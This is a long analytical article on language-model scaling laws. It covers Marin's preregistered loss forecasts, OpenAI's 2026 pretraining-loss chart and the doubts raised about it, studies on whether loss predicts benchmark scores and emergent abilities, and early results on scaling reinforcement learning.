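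Much of the work was in choosing suitable training settings for each size. Marin used one recipe to turn a compute budget into a complete configuration, including the learning rate. The recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs by multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this correction alone reduces the rate to about a fifth of its reference value. Poorly tuned large runs had distorted the scaling curves in earlier experiments, so a rule like this may matter as much to the forecast as the formula fitted to the losses.

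The small runs also covered a wide range of ratios between data and model size, which helps a fit separate the effect of one from the other. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, for example, was trained on only about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest model. Marin has released the models, the recipe and the data behind its charts, so others can repeat the analysis. But the recipe is for compute-optimal training, and the 0.2% result doesn't establish similar accuracy for the heavily over-trained models that many companies release.

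Marin later did the same with a mixture-of-experts model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active on each token. The website that reposted Liang's announcement describes the outcome as better than predicted. A loss below the forecast is still a forecasting error, and the size of that error shows how accurate the law was. Both Marin runs used 10²³ FLOP, hundreds of times less compute than Llama 3's largest model.

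### The dispute over a slowdown

While open projects were developing these forecasts, the largest companies stopped publishing losses for their main models. People debating whether pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains therefore relied mostly on anonymous reports and impressions of finished products.

In November 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts that OpenAI's Orion model had improved on earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

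The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this interpretation. It reported that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is plausible given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that could transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one had little reason to sell the large one. Understanding AI found this account illuminating, but neither side published a loss curve that could have settled the matter.

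OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend.

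Transformer attributes the pause mainly to two causes. One was a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed its processors to serve customers and run experiments. Multiplying pretraining compute by a hundred every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold every year, which You considered unrealistic. The other was that reasoning training, done after pretraining, brought comparable gains for much less compute. You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

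This explanation is compatible with the scaling laws, which don't include the price of a run. A smaller improvement in Orion than in GPT-4 would be evidence against them only if the two models had comparable increases in compute. A tenfold increase should reduce loss less than GPT-4's 70-fold increase did, even if everything works.

Google made the opposite claim when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". He credited both pretraining and later training. Without published losses, this claim was as hard to check as the earlier reports of disappointment.

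### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to 2026

OpenAI broke with this secrecy on 22 November 2026, when it published *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity and Intelligence* charts the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wants developers to compare such figures and agree on limits based partly on them. The test text is again internal code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company held out from training.

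Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft had permission to use. The table below lists the losses the two companies stated. Its last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct tokens, which is the exponential of minus the loss.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token |
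|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model tested on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Progress was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and dropped steeply to below 0.8 during 2026.

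GPT-4.5 disappointed users, but it predicted text better than its predecessors, so the large training run had lowered the loss. This helps settle part of the earlier dispute. OpenAI evidently decided the improvement was not worth the price of running such a large model, at least while cheaper methods were available.

The long flat stretch is also compatible with steady progress in efficiency. A company that finds a better training method can use it to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. GPT-5's reduced pretraining compute suggests that OpenAI used some of its progress to make the model smaller and cheaper. Mowshowitz notes that most of the improvement users saw between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and from reasoning. A chart of pretraining loss can't show that improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers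 greatly increases what it can do but does not reduce pretraining loss at all.

OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It says AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It doesn't say how much of the improvement came from compute, data or methods.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining continues to improve. This is a fair conclusion about OpenAI's models if the measurements are sound. But improvement alone does not show that the loss fell at the rate a scaling law predicts, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

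### A chart with dates instead of compute

A power law relates loss to compute for models trained in the same way. OpenAI's chart relates loss to the date, and both compute and training methods changed over time. In terms of effective compute, the loss at date t is

L(t) = E + (C₀ / (g(t) × C(t)))^α

where C(t) is the training compute and g(t) is the gain from better methods and data. Someone who sees only L(t) can't work out any of the other quantities. A flat line, for example, could mean that C and g both stood still or that g rose while C fell.

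A model's date can be a misleading guide to the compute used to train it. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company that develops coding models, gives the compute for the company's largest run in each generation. V3, from early 2026, used 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and V5, from September, used 1.63 × 10²⁴. Magic estimates that its methods became about 260 times as efficient between the two, so the V5 run had about 110 times as much effective compute, though it used less than half the actual compute. A chart of Magic's losses by date would show a steep fall, caused by more efficient methods rather than more compute.

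Magic also trained models of different sizes with its V5 method and plotted their losses against compute, which comes much closer to testing the law. The table gives the losses in bits per byte of text. The mathematics column shows the loss on worked solutions that another model wrote.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
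| 1.1 × 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

Loss falls with every step up in compute and on every kind of text, but the last step, a tenfold increase, brings less than half the improvement of the one before. A power law with a floor also flattens, but more gradually. A curve drawn through the three smaller runs predicts a loss of about 0.189 on private code for the largest run, whose actual loss was 0.194. On that curve, the gap corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in compute.

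Three points are barely enough to fix a curve with three constants, so this calculation is rough. The largest run might have been poorly tuned or short of fresh data, or the curve might really be bending. The measurements are also a company's own, made on private text and published in a post that advertises its efficiency. Even so, they give researchers information that a chart by date does not.

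The unknown floor makes OpenAI's numbers still harder to interpret. Total loss fell 16%, from 0.91 to 0.76. If the floor for this code is 0.50, the reducible loss fell from 0.41 to 0.26. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, that would take about 13 times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.65, the reducible loss fell from 0.26 to 0.11, which would take roughly 125 times as much. The exponent for OpenAI's code may also be different. OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor and expects progress on this measure to look slower as models approach it.

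### Doubts about the measurements

Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the chart might not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o and later models used one of about 200,000.

A larger vocabulary usually makes tokens longer, so each one contains more information and is harder to predict. Suppose the old tokenizer divides the test code into 300,000 tokens and the new one divides it into 285,000. At a loss of 0.91 nats per token, the old total is 273,000 nats. A model that predicts the code equally well with the new tokens has the same total, but its loss per token is 0.96. Without a correction, the change would make the later models look worse than they are. It could hide progress after GPT-4, but it couldn't explain the fall in 2026.

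A later switch to shorter tokens could produce a false improvement. To take the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without any better prediction, however, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 20% more tokens. Suleyman, whose announcement Mowshowitz quotes, said that MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so those two sets of results are directly comparable. For other companies he suggested bits per byte, the unit Magic uses:

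bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

This removes the effect of token length, although companies would still need to share a test set. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* quotes Suleyman as saying that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. That is generally true, but the article omits the exception he made for MAI-2.

The test set may also be a weakness. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Still, chance alone probably can't explain the fall in loss. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of about 0.02, far smaller than the drop of 0.15 since GPT-4. Neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but every model is tested on the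 same text, so much of the error cancels when comparing them.

More seriously, the code may not be representative. A model trained on more programs will predict code better, even if it has improved little at other kinds of text. OpenAI leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the chart because their training data made code a poor measure of their general ability. The same problem affects later models to a lesser degree if the share or quality of code in their training data increased. Losses on a fixed collection of ordinary prose would show how much of the improvement is specific to programming.

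The philosopher Toby Ord, who had earlier called scaling poor but predictable, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Leakage could cause such an artefact. A company's programs share libraries, coding habits and copied passages, so newer models might have been trained on code very similar to the test code even if the snapshot itself was never in their training data.

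Microsoft reached a similar loss with its own model, which makes a large artefact less likely. Suleyman placed MAI-2's loss in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, well below GPT-4's. MAI-2 appears to be the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active on each token.

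The two companies are not fully independent, since Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and may have used similar data or methods. A single figure also can't confirm the shape of OpenAI's curve. Microsoft's result suggests that recent pretraining can reach a loss near 0.82 on this code, but only OpenAI has measured the further drop to 0.76.

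## Tests of whether loss predicts benchmark scores

People who use a model care less about its loss than about whether it can answer questions, write programs or do mathematics. If loss reliably predicted benchmark scores, a developer who can forecast a large model's loss could also forecast its abilities. The evidence that loss predicts benchmark scores is much weaker than the evidence that loss itself is predictable.

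### Abilities that appear at a certain scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As training compute increases, the score stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance. The paper collects dozens of examples from published tests, some of which appear below.

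| Task | Smallest model in its family to clearly beat guessing | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
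| Word in Context (whether a word has the same sense in two sentences) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at larger scales, as happened with Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and without the changes they had proposed.

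However, an ability does not always appear at the same scale. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, did not. Wei and colleagues suspect this is because PaLM had better training data and a better design. Many of the charts also have few data points. On Word in Context, the PaLM models just before and after the rise differ roughly tenfold in compute, so the chart can't show whether the score jumped or climbed steadily between them.

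### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the way researchers score answers can create these jumps. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Answers fully correct |
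|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

When a model's per-token accuracy on 20-token answers rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the average number of correct tokens rises steadily from 16 to 19.8. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the same model goes from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. A small test exaggerates the contrast, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has a 56% chance of getting none of 50 questions fully right.

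Wei and colleagues had already found evidence for part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that BIG-Bench had proposed separate measures for how linear a task's improvement is and how much it resembles a breakthrough.

The reply explains why a smooth improvement can look sudden, but the sudden change may still matter. An answer that is 90% right is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum or a working program, so for that person the rise from 1% to 82% is real. The reply also does not show when the rise will come. To forecast it from small models, a developer would have to predict larger models' accuracy on the tokens of these particular answers, and the average loss over all text does not provide that.

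Some jumps also occur on tasks that don't require a long answer. Wei and colleagues point out that several of their examples are classification tasks, in which the model only chooses among given options. They conclude that scoring without partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps.

### Thresholds in the loss

Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's quality because models trained with equal compute can have different losses. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared benchmark scores directly with loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and basic design. They saved copies of the three main models about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

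Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models of all sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

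To check whether scoring had created this threshold, the team rescored the two sets of exam questions using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that is certain of a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. In the experiment, the score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

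This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain some jumps. Du and colleagues suspect that whether scores jump depends on the test's difficulty, because scores rose from the start on RACE, another multiple-choice test with a similar format, where the model can find the answers in a passage.

The threshold is of limited use for forecasting, because the team found it only by training models that crossed it. If every model had stopped at a loss of 2.3, their scores on the exam questions would not have shown that improvement was close. Because the threshold is known only approximately, the compute needed to reach it is also very uncertain. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that reducing the loss from 2.20 to 2.15 takes a little over twice the compute. The 2.2 figure also applies only to this text and tokenizer, so a developer with different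 data can't use it.

### The same loss on different data

The relation between loss and ability seems to depend on keeping the training data fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a study in which models pretrained on the same data showed the same relation even when they differed in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer. The relation therefore holds more broadly than Du and colleagues' experiments could show.

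In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared published models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. A fair comparison requires testing all the models on the same text, and the result changed depending on which text was used.

On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, models with equal loss on C4 did equally well whichever text collection they had trained on. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better than other models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama appeared to be the better training text when loss was measured on C4, but C4 appeared better when loss was measured on code. A claim that abilities appear at a particular loss therefore needs to specify the text used to measure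 that loss, and may not hold for models trained on other data.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how the calculation of a multiple-choice score weakens its link to compute. They used five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family, and they repeated this at every step of the calculation:

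1. The model gives a probability to the text of the correct option, and its logarithm is the starting score.
2. The evaluator divides that probability by the total for all the options, to get the correct option's share.
3. The answer counts as right if the correct option has the largest share.

At the first step, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge. After the second step, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the third step weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

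Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. In the invented figures below, a larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability than a smaller one does, but still gets the question wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
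| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has learned which answers are plausible, and this has raised the probability of the tempting wrong answer even more than that of the right one. Forecasting the score requires predicting both probabilities, but a scaling law for loss only predicts the probability a model gives to text that actually occurs.

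The finding also qualifies the 2023 reply, which has the same lead author. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a continuous measure does not restore predictability if that measure still depends on the wrong options. The Brier score, for example, followed compute no better than the correct option's share did. Finding scaling laws for the wrong answers too might help, and the researchers found some signs that this is possible.

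### Averages and single tasks

Individual irregularities partly cancel when researchers average over many tests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and related their loss to their average error on 17 tasks. The kind of curve they used can be written in terms of the score as

score = b + a × e^(c × L)

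where L is the loss on a fixed test text and a, b and c are fitted constants. The average followed the curve well, while the individual tasks were much harder to predict.

Averaging would explain much of this difference. If each of 17 scores deviates from its own trend by 4 points, and the deviations are independent, their average deviates by only about 1 point. The average can also improve smoothly while one of the tasks gets worse, so an accurate forecast of the average is weak evidence about any particular ability.

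Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple curve of this kind. They sorted the other 28 into five groups, according to whether scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

The 39% excludes tasks on which models clearly improved but along an S-shaped curve, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Some tasks may also look irregular only because of how researchers tested them. Lourie and colleagues compared results on 10 of the tasks with those from a second set of models. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set and improved smoothly in the second, though the two evaluations used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the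 second set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Whether performance on a task scales regularly depends on the models and the test procedure as well as the task, so a developer has to check each time. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement methods might make more tasks predictable.

### Tasks that get worse with scale

Researchers use the term inverse scaling for tasks on which larger models do worse. In an early example, larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat human falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions, on the TruthfulQA benchmark. This happens because a model that gets better at predicting human text also gets better at predicting its common errors. The test's makers had chosen questions that were difficult for GPT-3, which may have exaggerated the effect.

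Wei and colleagues list other harms that can grow with model size. On BBQ, a test of social bias, larger models could be more biased when a question did not contain enough information to answer it. Larger models could also produce more toxic text and were more likely to memorise their training data. Putting examples of helpful and harmless answers in the prompt reduced toxicity, and removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorisation.

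Extrapolating a decline in benchmark scores is no safer than extrapolating an improvement. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing, but the largest scored more than 20 points above that level. GPT-4 similarly reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect. Researchers call the pattern U-shaped when scores fall and then rise with scale. Scores from the falling part of the curve don't indicate that a rise will follow.

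These cases show that a lower loss does not guarantee better behaviour on every task, even when the loss is measured perfectly, but they don't show that declines are common among the abilities developers care about most. Many of Lourie and colleagues' irregular tasks have noisy scores or no trend, rather than scores that reliably worsen as models grow.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

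Many forecasts work in two stages, first predicting a loss from compute and then a score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried leaving out the loss. The team, at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted

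−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. With four options, for example, a score of 40% becomes 20%.

The table shows the curve for an invented benchmark with α = 0.2 and a score of 10% at the starting compute.

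| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 10.0% | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 23.4% | 13.4 points |
| 100 | 40.0% | 16.6 points |
| 1,000 | 56.1% | 16.1 points |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 13.3 points |

The score rises slowly, speeds up and slows down again, although the same smooth formula applies throughout. A simple model of a 20-token answer would produce this shape. The probability of the whole answer is e^(−20 × loss per token), so if the loss falls towards zero as a power law, the negative logarithm of the probability does too. OpenAI had used a similar measure to forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems. However, real benchmarks mix questions of different difficulty, so this argument does not prove that the formula should hold. Krajewski and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

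The formula was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 3.0 |
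| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 5.6 |

The direct formula's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors. A small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger error in the predicted score where the score changes quickly with loss.

These results show that single tasks can be predictable, but the test conditions favoured the formula. All the runs in this test used the same recipe and data, and the fit excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance. The fits were unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Models trained only on C4, a dataset of web text, stayed near chance on code and mathematics, although their scores on eight other tests still followed the formula. A 6.7-fold gap is also small compared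 with the roughly 70-fold increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Forecasts from the early part of a run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network. They trained it on records of 144 training runs by other researchers, covering models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 text datasets. The network predicts the benchmark scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to each token of a test text.

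Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve that relates average loss to score. Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true loss at each later point in the run, so all of its error came from predicting score from loss. The curve's error was about four times as high on runs with a new design or much larger models as on repeats of familiar runs.

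The team then removed parts of the network's input to find out what helped. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network that was given the task's earlier scores. The probabilities of individual tokens accounted for the other 10%. Average loss added nothing beyond the earlier scores, which counts against the idea that a single loss figure sums up a model's abilities.

The network can help a developer decide whether to continue a run. Given the first fifth of two runs, it correctly predicted which would end with the better score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the S-shaped curve. Its uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since the range meant to contain 80% of the results contained 78%.

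However, the network can't forecast scores for a model whose training hasn't started. Predicting the end of a run from its first fifth is a fivefold extrapolation in compute, similar to Apple's. The network did well on 13 tasks that were missing from its training records, but it was still given scores on those tasks from the start of each run. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, so its accuracy on written answers and longer work is unknown.

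### The best scores among released models

Models in controlled experiments vary less in data, design and later training than released models do. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the scores of about 7,000 released models and model versions on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, rather than the average score, to measure what developers can achieve with that much compute.

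The estimated frontier at 10²⁴ FLOP was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. To test whether the frontier holds over time, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and compared it with models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the frontier was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, more than the intended 2% of new models scored above the old frontier, because developers were getting better scores from the same pretraining compute.

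The 2-point figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a line drawn far too high would have every model below it and would also miss the target by exactly 2 points. The researchers therefore also used a measure that penalises a line for lying too far from the scores. By that measure, their curve was only about 21% better on new models than a flat line that didn't depend on compute. They also restricted the comparison to the range of compute that both periods covered, so it tests whether the frontier holds for a few months, not whether it extends to larger models.

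Base models, which had received only pretraining, often scored lower than others trained with less compute. The best scores after later training rose with compute much more consistently. Base models were already close to those best scores on MMLU-Pro but well below them on MATH and IFEval, where later training matters more. Pretraining compute therefore roughly indicates what developers can eventually get from a model, but it is a poor predictor of how any particular model will score.

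### Abilities that nobody predicted

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI relates the losses of the company's models to their abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning steps. He says that models with a loss below 0.8 gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and that the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses.

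Du and colleagues found abilities that were absent above a certain loss and present below it, which makes the general idea plausible. But their models shared the same data and design, and OpenAI's did not. Over the same period, OpenAI changed the training that follows pretraining and let its models reason for longer, and pretraining loss reflects neither change. The loss is also measured on the company's code, while one of the abilities is mathematics. With only a few models that improved in many ways at once, we can't conclude that lower loss alone produced the abilities.

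The figures also do not establish precise thresholds. Each is the loss of a model that OpenAI happened to train, so an ability could have appeared anywhere between that model and the one before. The mathematical results may also look sudden partly because scoring is all-or-nothing. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 13% of 200-step proofs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 82%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore greatly increase the number of problems solved, though this assumes that the model can already identify which steps to try.

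Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet. This forecast is hard to refute because almost any impressive new result in that range would seem to confirm it. The forecast would be more informative if OpenAI named the abilities in advance and published results of the same tests on models with higher losses.

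The evidence supports his admission of ignorance better than it supports his loss levels. Every method of predicting scores described here needs an existing test, and most also need smaller models that do better than guessing on it. Under those conditions, an average over many tasks is the easiest to forecast. For a single task that improves regularly, the typical error is around 2 points when compute grows five- to sevenfold with the same data and training method, though it can exceed 5 points. These methods can't forecast an ability that has no test, because there are no earlier scores to extrapolate from. A developer who expects a large fall in loss therefore has good reason to test the new model widely, but can't tell from the loss which abilities to test for.

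## Experiments on scaling reinforcement learning and answering time

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while their pretraining loss barely moved. Epoch AI found large gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, but its claim is consistent with the nearly flat loss.

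Developers also use compute after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. They also let models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute for each question.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and a program marks each one +1 if right and −1 if wrong. If 4 are right, the average mark is −0.5, so each right answer is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 answers get the same mark, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing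 from the problem, so pretraining has to produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

### OpenAI's o1 curves

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One chart plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used to answer. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI omitted their numbers.

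Toby Ord later measured the charts and found that each covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more training and from about 20% to 80% with more answering time. The points lay close to straight lines, but the lines can't continue for long. The line for answering time rises 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so it would pass 100% after less than another fivefold increase.

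### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to study how reinforcement learning scales. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the model's success rate on them after every 100 updates.

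They fitted an S-shaped curve to these success rates:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When C is far above C_mid, the formula is approximately A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The curve therefore approaches its ceiling as a power law, but has a different shape earlier in the run.

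The difference mattered when the team estimated the ceiling of its largest run from the first half of the data.

| GPU-hours included in the fit | Ceiling from a power law | Ceiling from the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The run levelled off near 0.65. A power law can fit the nearly straight middle of an S-shaped curve only if its ceiling is too high, and it gave the correct ceiling only when fitted to the later part of the run.

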